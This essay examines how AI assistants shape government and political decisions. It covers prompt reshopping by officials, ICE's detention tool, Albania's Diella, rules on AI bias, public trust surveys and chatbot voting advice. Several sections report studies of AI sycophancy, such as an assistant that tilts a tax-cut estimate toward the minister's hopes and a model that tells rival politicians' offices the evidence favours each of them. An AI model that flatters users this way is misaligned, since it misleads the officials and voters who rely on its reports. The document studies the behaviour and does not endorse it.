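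Officials can avoid unwelcome advice without overriding it, by rephrasing the question or changing the adviser, and an agency's override rates won't show this. Suppose an assistant endorses 80% of the policies that will work and 30% of those that won't. A single endorsement is useful evidence, because a policy that will work is 2.7 times as likely to get one as a policy that won't. But suppose a minister rephrases her question up to five times and stops when she gets an endorsement. If the answers are independent, she will get one for almost every policy that will work and for 83% of those that won't, so the endorsement is very weak evidence that the policy will work.

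This calculation treats the five answers as independent, but answers from one model will usually be similar. A minister determined to get an endorsement might therefore do better to switch models.

AlgorithmWatch supports advice from the German government and Cambridge's Bennett Institute that officials should try several prompts for any task, because small changes in wording can change an answer in surprising ways. In one of its tests, a model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a university economics institute, but at 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. Many people would instead find the argument more convincing if it came from an opponent.

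The minister needs to consider all the answers. If she asks five times and gets one endorsement, she has strong evidence that the policy will fail. The chance of that result is 36% if the policy won't work and less than 1% if it will. If she shows her colleagues only the endorsement, they will draw the opposite conclusion.

### How much officials use assistants

The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in 2026. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, most often for background research, writing and editing, or brainstorming.

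These figures are weak evidence of deference, because someone whose view AI "informs" may only have read a summary. The survey also combines members of Congress, their staff and federal agency officials, three groups with very different amounts of power.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% vs 57%) and to find it helpful in shaping their views (30% vs 23%), although President Trump has often called AI "woke". About 13% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans avoided AI entirely at work.

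In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran bills and proceedings from two Congresses through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classed 25% of the documents in the Congressional Record from the most recent three months as AI-generated. Most of these were probably minor. AI had largely written 26% of "extensions of remarks", where members put congratulations and commentary, but only about 3% of floor speeches.

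The AI-written text was more socially progressive than other text from members of the same party, and the difference was about 30% of the gap between the parties. Decker found no such difference in substantive legislation, and suspects that it reflects the models' writing style and the kinds of documents members use AI to write. Claude rated the ideology of the text, though its ratings matched outside measures well. Decker also discovered a statistical error and withdrew a finding that staff keep their AI habits when they move to another office.

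A detector can identify AI-written text, but not whether an official took advice from AI. It would miss a senator who asks a chatbot how to vote and then writes her own speech.

There is even less evidence about ministers. New Scientist magazine used a freedom of information request to get the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. AlgorithmWatch reports that they were seven fairly simple questions, including which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious".

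British departments have also bought different AI assistants. The Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini, while the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT accounts for 2,500 civil servants. Nothing suggests that either department chose its assistant for its political answers. But officials in the two departments who work on the same policy could now get different advice, and one who disliked her assistant's answer could ask the other to put the same question to his.

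### Albania's "AI minister"

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented a program called Diella as a member of his cabinet, responsible for public procurement. He said it would make government contracts free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website for public services, where it helped people find and request official documents. An Albanian actress has sued over its animated face, which she says the government copied from hers without her consent.

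The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella, so a human politician still has the authority, even though Diella's title suggests that a government has put a machine in charge of ministers' decisions. When Rama announced the appointment, the government did not explain how people would oversee Diella's work on contracts.

A program could plausibly help choose a bid if officials have already fixed the criteria, because the task can then be fairly well defined. If Diella chose a company that ministers wanted to reject and they signed the contract anyway, that would show that Rama's government defers to it. Even then, ministers could change the criteria before the next contract.

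### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports immigrants, has used an automated risk tool since 2012 to advise officers on whom to detain. The tool weighs the danger a person poses to the public and the chance they will abscond. The Intercept (2020) reports that it originally had four possible outputs: detention without bond, detention with the possibility of bond, release, and referral to a supervisor.

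The Obama administration hoped the tool would lead officers to detain fewer low-risk people. Many officers disliked this. They could record an objection to the tool's assessment, and *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) analysed these objections in 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. The table compares two versions of the tool.

| Officers' objections to the tool's rating of danger | Version in use in 2012 | Version in use in 2016 |
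|---|---|---|
| Cases rated low risk | 33% | 20% |
| Cases rated high risk | 18% | 2% |

The administration also changed the tool to suit the officers, so these figures alone don't show that officers had learned to defer to it. It used 19 versions in those years, and Koulish and Calvo report that it added, removed and reweighted risk factors to reduce objections. Evans and Koulish, who obtained the scoring rules through a lawsuit, found in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that ICE had changed the scores for some crimes and the thresholds between risk levels, so that characteristics it had once counted as low risk became moderate risk.

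Officers also changed how often they objected. Objections fell from 30% to a little over 15% in the year after the 2012 election, and rose from about 4% to almost 14% before the 2016 election. The tool did not change during either period. On 26 September 2016 the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Officers objected to an average of 26% of low ratings for danger over a 44-day period, but to 43.5% the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the day after that. A change in how dangerous the people being assessed were is unlikely to explain such a rapid rise.

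ICE removed the option of bond in 2015. On 5 June 2017, under Trump, it removed the recommendation to release. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, said in a statement quoted by Defense One (2018) that it had made the change to align ICE's procedures with the president's executive order on immigration enforcement. The department did not claim that immigrants had become riskier.

The tool could now recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor, and ICE also cut referrals by two-thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after the change. The share of people released fell from about 10% to about 5%. Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to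 overrule officers who chose release.

Before the change, Hausman reports, the officers had overridden well over half of the recommendations to release but almost none of the recommendations to detain. Many of them probably wanted to detain people anyway. They also answered to supervisors, unlike the judges who set bail in criminal cases. ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time, so Hausman couldn't isolate the effect of the new recommendations. But the drop in releases is good evidence that changing the software affected whether people were detained.

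The political leadership disliked one of the tool's outputs and rejected it for every future case. No official had to defend overriding the tool in an individual case, and each detention file still contained a recommendation from a risk assessment. Rejecting advice this way is easier than overriding it case by case, and harder for outsiders to notice.

Civil liberties lawyers sued ICE's New York office over the policy, arguing that the law required the office to assess each person individually. In 2020 a federal judge ordered it to do so, according to the ACLU's *NYCLU and Bronx Defenders Statement on Preliminary Injunction in No-Release Lawsuit* (2020). The order came nearly three years after ICE removed the recommendation to release. The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* reports that a later settlement secured the right to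 an individual assessment for people whom ICE arrests in New York, though both accounts come from the winning side.

### Rules on the political content of models

Governments can also influence an assistant's answers before they buy it. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directing agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. That December the administration said it would require companies to measure political bias in the models they sell to the government.

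The complaint has some basis. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites several studies which found that language models lean left on American political issues. A government could reasonably refuse to buy an adviser with a known slant, just as it could refuse to hire a biased economist. But a government is also a party to the disputes on which it wants neutral advice. An administration that dislikes a model's answer on immigration could sincerely call the answer biased even if the evidence supported it.

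The order forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them. An official can still tell a neutral model to write the case for her party's policy, which is legitimate as long as she doesn't present the result as impartial advice.

Officials can also settle part of the answer when they define the task. The Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk informally led, planned to use an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. In the essay *AI in Government*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that AI cannot be an objective analyst in such a project because it serves people with a partisan aim. If officials decide in advance to cut about half the rules, the program can help choose which ones to cut but can't advise them to keep 90%.

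The essay still describes AI as well suited to some government work, such as the nonpartisan revision of old laws, which Ireland has done using people. It recommends that agencies publish details of each use of AI, as Canada's do. This would have helped with the detention tool, since outsiders had to request and sue for the records that revealed how it worked.

### Measuring sycophancy

Sometimes nobody needs to change the assistant, because it already leans towards what the user thinks. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured this tendency and tested whether it affected people's choices.

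Researchers gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and judging public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to chat with an ordinary AI assistant, chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decide without a chat.

The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it, and was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet participants who used it moved away from their initial leanings on average. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. The assistant also made participants somewhat more accurate on questions with a right answer.

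Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% wrongly expected the assistant to push people further in the direction they already leaned. Conlon and Schwardmann think the assistant's flattery mattered less than the useful facts and counterarguments it gave. The more sycophantic version reduced the benefit, but even it did not make participants significantly more extreme than those who had no chat.

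Users rated the more sycophantic assistant as less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that their ordinary assistant was about as sycophantic as the average, and that sycophancy showed no clear trend over time.

This is encouraging for officials who ask an assistant about questions on which they have only a slight opinion. It is weaker evidence about a minister who has publicly committed to a position, because the participants had just read about each decision and most had little reason to defend their first thought. They also couldn't switch models or spend an afternoon rephrasing the question. Conlon and Schwardmann cite another experiment, on divisive political issues, in which standard models had no effect on attitudes, although more explicitly sycophantic ones sometimes did.

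### Egorov and Sonin's model of political advice

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, analyses sycophancy as a problem of communication. The AI adviser has more information than the user about some relevant fact, such as what a tax cut would do to growth, and sends the user a message about it. Its objective rewards pleasing the user as well as accuracy.

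This can mislead even a careful user. Suppose a tax cut will add either nothing or 1% to national income, and a finance minister hopes for 2%. An honest assistant that rounds to whole numbers would report 0% or 1%. A sycophantic one moves three-quarters of the way from the truth to her hope before it rounds. It gets 1.5% if the true figure is zero and 1.75% if it is 1%, so it reports 2% in both cases.

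If the minister takes the report literally, she will think her tax cut is much better than it is. If she knows the assistant is sycophantic, she will discount the 2%, but she still can't tell which of the two figures is true. In Egorov and Sonin's model, sophisticated users correct for the predictable bias but learn less than they would from an honest adviser, because the messages vary less with the facts. Naive users mistake the bias for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs.

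In the model, distortion matters most when a person's hopes and expectations conflict, as they do for a minister who wants her party's tax cut to succeed but suspects it won't. She most needs honest advice, because without the distortion her doubts might lead her to change the policy. Distortion matters less for a user who both wants a policy to work and already believes it will, although many people worry most about this user because an assistant might trap her in an echo chamber.

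In the model, better-informed users get more informative and less tilted advice. This suggests that a minister might benefit from having her civil servants brief her before she asks the assistant, rather than afterwards. But making users more sophisticated doesn't always help, because it can make the AI's messages worse even as it improves how users interpret them.

All of this depends on the assumption about the AI's objective, which a theoretical model can't prove. Egorov and Sonin propose testing real assistants by keeping the facts the same, varying what users say they want separately from what they say they believe, and seeing how the advice changes.

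The test in which AlgorithmWatch swapped one German politician for another shows why the separation matters. The model was replying to two emails about regulating AI. The email from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, supported strong rules and expressed concern that big companies would otherwise entrench their power. The email from Merz's office expressed concern about the cost of complying with such rules. The model told each office, with medium confidence, that the evidence favoured that office's side.

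The emails differed in both the politician's party and the views expressed, so the example can't show which difference changed the answer. The model may have tailored its answer to please each office, or it may have given extra weight to the arguments in the email. Either way, the evidence would have appeared to support each politician. AlgorithmWatch adds that this did not happen in every test, and that some answers included a note that the request assumed a particular view.

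### Arguing against what people believe

Assistants can also move people toward views they don't welcome. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants discussed one of the claims they believed with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

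The researchers randomly chose what participants read before the conversation, then measured how much their agreement with the claim changed on a scale from 0 to 4.

| What participants read first | Average change in agreement | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.20 | |
| General warning that AI can be biased | about the same | close to none |
| Warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party | −0.93 | 23% |
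| The same warning, with details of Sam Altman's links to that party | −0.86 | 28% |

Without a warning, 34% of participants gave up the claim completely, compared with 22% after the strongest warning. That warning used true but selective facts about Altman, the head of OpenAI. Participants closer to the Republicans read that he had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, and those closer to the Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. A politician could use facts like these to try to discredit ChatGPT with either party's voters without lying.

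DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that participants who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more in their conversations. This fits motivated reasoning, although it can also be sensible to question a source more closely after hearing that it is biased. The warnings had similar effects on strong and weak partisans.

People seem to object more to a machine's supposed politics than to its being a machine. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read short arguments about public policies. The arguments moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody as the author. The researchers chose less divisive policies, so the result might not hold for abortion or immigration.

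### Whether the same arguments would move politicians

The ChatGPT experiment shows that people will often accept a conclusion they had rejected a few minutes earlier, which is evidence against the claim that nobody accepts unwelcome machine advice. But the participants were members of the public who lost nothing by changing a survey answer. A Republican congressman who has promised for years that tax cuts pay for themselves would have to explain his change of mind to his voters, his donors and his party's leaders, so ChatGPT could convince him in private and he could still vote for the tax cut.

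Politicians may also be harder to convince. Asking people to justify their reading of the evidence reduced bias among the public but not among Danish politicians, so a debate with a chatbot might only give politicians practice at defending their position. But in a private chat, a minister can admit to an AI assistant that she was wrong without embarrassing herself in front of a rival, which may make her more willing to listen than she would be in a committee.

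But she would usually have to ask for the challenge. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue against the participants, whereas most officials use assistants for research and drafting. The answer also depends heavily on how the question is asked. A minister who asks how to eliminate a trade deficit may get a formula, while one who asks whether trade deficits are harmful may be told that most economists think the worry is misplaced. Participants who saw the strongest warning were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their own opinions.

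Voters could punish politicians for following an assistant's advice. The strongest warning reduced participants' support for politicians using AI to gather information about policy. Shulman's argument that public advice from a trusted machine would put pressure on leaders is therefore weaker if half of the electorate thinks the machine belongs to the other side. A politician could then gain support by rejecting even its good advice.

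A party might trust an assistant that its allies built. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that such an assistant could be more persuasive when it disagreed with the party, because members would have less reason to suspect its motives. But the party's leaders might find it easy to have the assistant changed if it disagreed with them too often.

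## The argument that trust in consumer assistants will carry over to public decisions

Polonski's story of an assistant that recommends a vote and offers to cast it comes with a reason why its owner might agree. With enough data, Polonski wrote, an assistant could give recommendations "far more accurate and personalized than we'd receive from even our closest friends". The argument that people will extend this trust from private choices to public ones has four steps:

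1. People increasingly rely on assistants for private choices.
2. Good experience with an assistant makes people trust it.
3. That trust carries over to public questions.
4. People then want machine help with public questions, or at least accept it.

Trust could carry over in two ways. A woman who likes her assistant's recipes and travel plans might ask it which party to vote for. She might also become more willing to let her council use AI to decide who gets housing. Asking a familiar assistant about a new subject is a smaller step than trusting a different system run by the council, so the argument could hold for voting advice but not for the council's use of AI.

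### How many people use assistants

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 American adults that February for the Pew Research Center. About half (49%) used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and about a quarter used them every day. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) gives the share of each age group that uses the most popular one:

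| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| 18–29 | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 27% | 41% | 55% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 17% | 25% | 37% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 6% | 10% | 19% |

Pew changed the question in 2026, so the latest increase is less certain than the earlier ones. Voice assistants are common too. Radio Ink's *AI-Linked Smart Speakers Reach 35% of US Homes, Pew Finds* reports from the same survey that 35% of adults own a smart speaker, although some may use it only to play music.

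People can use an assistant without relying on it for choices, as when they ask it for the boiling point of oil. The most common uses that Gottfried and colleagues found were searching for information (about four in ten adults) and tasks at work (38% of employed adults). Only 13% got news from chatbots, and 10% used them for emotional support. The survey asked whether people ever did these things, not whether they acted on the answers.

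The half of the population that didn't use chatbots may not start soon. Roughly seven in ten of them said they were unlikely to start in the next year, and six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason. Only 23% of people aged 65 and over used chatbots, and older Americans are more likely to vote than younger ones. The claim that people increasingly use assistants is well supported, but there is less evidence that they rely on them for private choices.

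### Use without trust

Americans' use of chatbots has grown, but their trust in AI has not risen steadily with it. The polling company Morning Consult asks Americans whether they trust each of ten AI brands to do the right thing, then subtracts the share who distrust the brand from the share who trust it. The average score was 6.2 in January 2025, about 12 in October and 8.5 in April 2026 (Laughlin 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). Chatbot use rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. On a separate question, the share of Americans who did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

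Trust grew with use for most of 2025, as the argument predicts, but then fell while use kept growing. Laughlin notes that the fall coincided with news about deepfakes, harm to chatbot users' mental health, and layoffs that companies attributed to AI. If the news caused the fall, people's own good experiences did not outweigh the news.

These averages combine people who use assistants with people who don't, so trust could have risen among users while falling among everyone else. People can also trust the assistant they use but no others. Google's Gemini gained six points of net trust in a year when seven of the ten brands lost some. On average, 58% of Americans had no opinion about a given brand, so many of them could still form one.

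Gottfried and colleagues' figures for different groups are a better test because they show both chatbot use in each group and how its members expect AI to affect them personally over the next 20 years.

| | Use chatbots | Expect a positive effect on themselves | Expect a negative effect on themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 23% | 31% |
| Under 30 | 66% | 20% | 37% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 17% | 28% |
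| Upper income | 66% | 34% | 24% |

Adults under 30 and upper-income adults are equally likely to use chatbots, but more of the younger group expect AI to affect them badly than well, while the reverse is true of the upper-income group. Experience with chatbots can't explain this difference unless the two groups have had very different experiences. The difference more likely comes from their prospects, since someone looking for a first job may have more to fear from AI than someone with a good salary.

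Trust in ChatGPT rose over the year in most of the countries for which Laughlin reports a trend, and fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia. In Japan, the share of people using ChatGPT rose by 15.5 percentage points, and trust rose too. This fits the claim that good experience builds trust, but people may instead have started using ChatGPT because they had come to trust it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects surveys from many countries that show hopes and worries about AI both growing. In 2025, 59% of people across 30 countries said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, while the share who said such products made them nervous rose to 52%. In an online survey of 47 countries, 58% of employees used AI at work fairly regularly and 53% trusted it. In most European and North American countries, about half of employees used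 it regularly but only 40% to 48% trusted it.

People may use a tool they don't trust because their employer expects it, or because it saves time even after they have checked its work. They may also trust an assistant's answers but not the company that sells it, and Morning Consult's question about doing the right thing is more about the company. The argument depends on people believing that the assistant gives good advice, which none of these surveys measured directly.

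### Whether good experience carries over

Americans are more hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on democracy and elections. In Laughlin's report, people who expected AI to improve their daily lives over the next five years outnumbered those who expected it to make them worse by 7 percentage points. For democracy and elections, pessimists outnumbered optimists by 16 points. In an earlier Pew survey, reported by Stanford HAI, 44% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, but only 9% expected a positive effect on elections. AI experts were far more hopeful than the public about medical care (84%) but only slightly more hopeful about elections (11%).

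Someone can expect AI to harm elections and still take its advice. For example, a voter may fear that fake videos will fool other people but trust her own assistant to explain a ballot measure. Americans trust themselves more than their institutions to use AI responsibly. The share who trusted themselves was 16 points higher than the share who did not, while the share who trusted the federal government was 28 points lower than the share who did not. Trust in one's own assistant may therefore do little to make people comfortable with the same technology when the government uses it. Millennials are an exception to the general pessimism. They expected more good than harm in all 11 areas that Morning Consult asked about, including democracy.

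Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv ran a field experiment to test more directly whether personal experience changes people's views about AI in government. King's College London summarises it in *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). In February 2023, Margalit and Raviv recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 1,502 workers completed all three stages.

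In the first stage, workers said how much they supported using an algorithm instead of a person for public decisions such as where to send police patrols and who should get parole or food stamps. They then heard about two further jobs. One paid $1, and the other paid $3 and was described as suiting people who were good at seeing the bigger picture.

Three days later, workers learned which job they had got. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a named staff member had. In fact, the researchers had assigned the jobs at random. Both jobs consisted of reading eight expert comments and rating how positive or negative they were. Some workers read comments about AI and others about fashion. Four to seven days after that, what seemed to be a different employer asked them again about algorithms in public policy.

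| | Change in support for algorithms in public policy (standardised scale) |
|---|---|
| An algorithm, not a person, assigned the job | 0.001 to 0.010, not significant |
| Worker read mostly positive comments about AI, not comments about fashion | 0.043 to 0.045, significant |

Workers' experience of the algorithm made no detectable difference to their views on policy, whether or not they got the better job. The largest estimated effect of the algorithm, taken at the top of its margin of error, would be about 0.025, a little over half the effect of the positive comments. The workers had noticed who or what assigned their job. Those assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, and some complained, including one who pointed out that algorithms sometimes have bugs.

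Workers who read comments about AI's benefits were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using it to decide where to increase enforcement against illegal building. Those who read about its risks were 8 points less likely. Neither set of comments had much effect on views about parole. People who were sceptical at first became more favourable after reading about the benefits, so there was little sign of the motivated reasoning that Hemesath and Tepe found when Germans read tables about AI.

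Margalit and Raviv suggest several reasons why experience had no effect. People may not see a connection between their own experience with an algorithm and how a government should use one, or they may judge public uses by their effects on society. The effect may also be too narrow for the experiment to detect. Someone who gets a job through an algorithm might become more willing to let the government hire staff that way, without changing her mind about using algorithms in parole decisions.

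The experiment is only indirect evidence about consumer assistants. Each worker had one brief encounter with an algorithm that judged them and could award them at most an extra $2. People who have spent years with an assistant that patiently answers their questions might respond differently. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, which was then a few months old. The researchers also asked about algorithms that replace officials, so the results are weak evidence about whether people would consult their own assistant about a vote. The experiment counts most strongly against the idea that people will accept algorithms in government simply because they have got used to them elsewhere.

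### How one failure affects trust in other systems

News of a government algorithm's failure can make people expect other government algorithms to fail. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. One used the real case of a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. In the other studies, the gap was usually between half a point and a full point.

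Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as alike but other people as individuals. They tested this by telling some participants that different states used different contractors and that the resulting algorithms had very little in common.

| | Expected another algorithm to fail | Expected another person to fail |
|---|---|---|
| No information about differences | 5.28 | 4.39 |
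| Told that the algorithms, or the people, had little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The gap almost disappeared, which also counts against the simpler explanation that people expect algorithms to make more mistakes. If so, the participants should have rated the algorithm worse in both cases. Knowing more about AI did not prevent this reaction, but people who were uncomfortable with new technology showed it more strongly.

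The effect also disappeared when a human oversaw the algorithm. After reading about an algorithm's failure in Michigan, participants gave an average of 5.39 when Ohio planned to let an algorithm decide alone, but 4.30 when the algorithm would assist a person who made the final decision. If Green is right that overseers often fail to catch errors, people may be wrong to find human oversight reassuring.

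Lost trust could affect what people do. Parents who read that an algorithm had miscalculated a family benefit in Michigan said they would be less likely to apply for it in their own state, if they needed it and the state used an algorithm. Their answers were about one point lower on a seven-point scale than those of parents who read about a person's mistakes. This was a survey, and a family short of money might apply anyway.

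These results don't show that distrust spreads more readily than trust, because Longoni and colleagues tested only failures. If people see all algorithms as alike, reading about one algorithm's success should also raise their opinion of others. In Margalit and Raviv's experiment, the effects of bad personal experience spread no further than those of good experience, and positive comments about AI had a somewhat stronger effect than negative ones.

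People can also infer too much from an AI's success. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study which found that people judge an AI as they would judge a person. They underestimate it when it fails at something humans find easy, and overestimate it when it succeeds at something humans find hard. A voter who has watched an assistant solve a difficult physics problem might therefore trust its judgment of a party's economic plan more than is justified.

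The two sets of experiments are consistent if people form their views of AI in government mainly from what they hear about AI in society, rather than from using it themselves. Distrust could then spread faster than trust, because scandals such as Robodebt stay in the news for years, while the press rarely reports that an assistant helped someone choose a good product. Longoni and colleagues cite a count of more than 370 incidents linked to AI and algorithms that the press had reported in three years, of which 140 involved government.

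### How private and public choices differ

People may also be right not to treat good advice on private choices as a sign of good advice on public decisions. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to find a cheaper phone contract. She pays the bill herself, so she will know within a month whether the advice was good, and if it was bad she can change her contract or her assistant. After a few dozen choices like this, she has a fair idea of how far to trust the assistant.

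If a woman who has used an assistant to choose phone contracts asks it how to vote in a local referendum on a new road, she may wait ten years to see the effects, and she will never see what would have happened without the road. She can't reverse the result by herself, and it binds her neighbours as well. Her experience with phone contracts is weak evidence of how well the assistant advises on referendums.

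The assistant would also need a different goal. A phone contract is good if it suits her, but a new road can suit her and harm other people. Suppose a town has 1,000 voters. The road would be worth £50 a year to each of 600 voters and would cost the other 400 voters £200 a year each in noise and lost business. Every voter has an assistant that correctly works out what is best for its owner. The road wins by 600 votes to 400, and the town loses £50,000 a year (£80,000 in losses minus £30,000 in gains).

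None of the assistants made a mistake. People who vote without assistants can produce the same result, but they sometimes think about their neighbours, which an assistant that has learned only its owner's preferences would not do. A better assistant could ask whether she wants to consider the other 400. It would then have to settle how much their losses should count, which is the kind of dispute about goals that made the grading algorithm so hard to defend.

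Polonski saw a related problem with personalised advice. An assistant infers what people want from what they did before, so its advice reflects "who we were yesterday". This does little harm when the assistant is choosing songs, but it could advise a voter who is starting to doubt her party to vote for it again because she always has.

Private and public choices differ only in degree. People ask assistants about pensions and medical treatment, where mistakes may take years to appear and may be impossible to undo. Some private choices also affect other people, as when a parent chooses a child's school. If people come to trust assistants with decisions like these, they may not see voting as very different.

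People could even be less careful with a vote than with a purchase, because a single vote almost never changes the result. A bad phone contract costs the woman money every month, but she has little to gain from checking the assistant's advice on the referendum. She might accept a recommendation on how to vote that she would have questioned if it were about her phone. Machine advice could then spread to public questions because people want to save effort, even if they don't trust the assistant much.

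Others may trust an assistant's advice on a vote but still think they should decide for themselves, in line with Raz's exception. An assistant that casts the vote also takes away more control than one that explains the candidates, and Polonski thought people feared losing control.

People may have no choice about accepting machine help when the government runs the system. Longoni and colleagues point out that people usually can't decide whether a person or an algorithm will calculate their unemployment benefit, only whether to apply. A benefits agency could therefore have a million people using its software without knowing how many of them trust it.

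## How much of a public decision citizens would hand over

A voter who asks an AI assistant what each party would do about rents keeps the decision for herself. She hands over part of it if she asks which party to choose, and nearly all of it if the assistant votes on her behalf. A country can also hand over decisions by letting AI advise its politicians or replace them. Support falls steeply as the AI's share of the decision grows, so people can look eager or hostile depending on which arrangement a pollster asks about.

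### Information about politics

For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. They estimate that as many as 13% of eligible voters, and 32% of chatbot users, had used a chatbot to look up politics before the vote. When respondents listed their sources of political information over the previous four weeks, 9% named chatbots and 54% named television.

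Of the people who had used chatbots this way, 87% found the information accurate and 62% saw no political bias. About 40% felt some influence on their voting intentions, and most of that group said the chatbot had encouraged them to vote. Even at the higher estimate of use, the users who felt influenced make up only about 5% of eligible voters.

Many of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They also ran experiments to test whether chatbots misinform people. In the first, 1,147 people researched two political topics, such as immigration or climate change, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated true and false statements before and after. Both methods increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones by almost the same amount. People with a chatbot finished about two minutes sooner. In a second experiment,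 with 1,711 people, instructing the chatbot to flatter users or to argue for one side made no detectable difference.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT could change people's minds considerably, but they had told it to argue against participants' beliefs. Someone just looking up facts may learn about as much from a chatbot as from a search engine. Luettgau and his colleagues did not test whether those facts helped anyone choose a party.

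Few American voters expected to use chatbots to learn about candidates before the congressional elections of November 2026. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a poll of 1,892 registered voters in May 2026, in which 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot for this and 58% said they were very unlikely to. Among voters under 35, 21% said they were likely to, compared with 8% of those over 65. But 62% of all respondents planned to use Google Search, which often shows an AI-written summary above its results, so many voters may read an AI's account of a candidate without asking for one.

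The article argues that 15% of voters could decide a close race. This is less likely than it sounds, because only 9% of undecided voters planned to use a chatbot, and most of the others who planned to use one had already picked a side. Chatbot use could still grow quickly. The article notes that the share of American voters who looked for political information online rose from 4% in 1996 to 29% in 2004.

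### Advice on which party to choose

AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI for election* (2025) reports that 10% of the more than 1,000 Dutch citizens surveyed said they were likely to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, while 77% said they were unlikely to.

Yet the Dutch have long taken voting advice from software. A voting advice application compares a user's answers to policy questions with each party's positions. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, an essay by a Stanford researcher who also advises Meta, reports that the Dutch application StemWijzer had nearly 7 million users in the week before the 2017 election. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat had over 21 million in 2021. People probably used these programs because they do one job in a way that users can check. Everyone gets the same questions, and nonpartisan organisations compile the parties'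 positions in advance. Trust in chatbots can't explain their use, because both were popular before ChatGPT existed.

Chatbots seem to give worse voting advice. Sho Miyazaki and a co-author invented 36,300 Japanese voters and asked several models which party each one should support in the country's 2026 election. Changing a voter's position on a single policy changed the chance of a given recommendation by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing the voter's sex or region changed it by 7 points at most. The models were right to respond more to policy views, but they overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, even though it holds about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house and three other parties had broadly similar positions on the issues in the test.

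The essay attributes the models' answers to their sources. The Communist Party publishes a daily newspaper that anyone can read free online, and the models often classified the party's site as independent journalism. Major Japanese newspapers have tried to block AI companies from collecting their articles. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by giving the models those articles and asking again.

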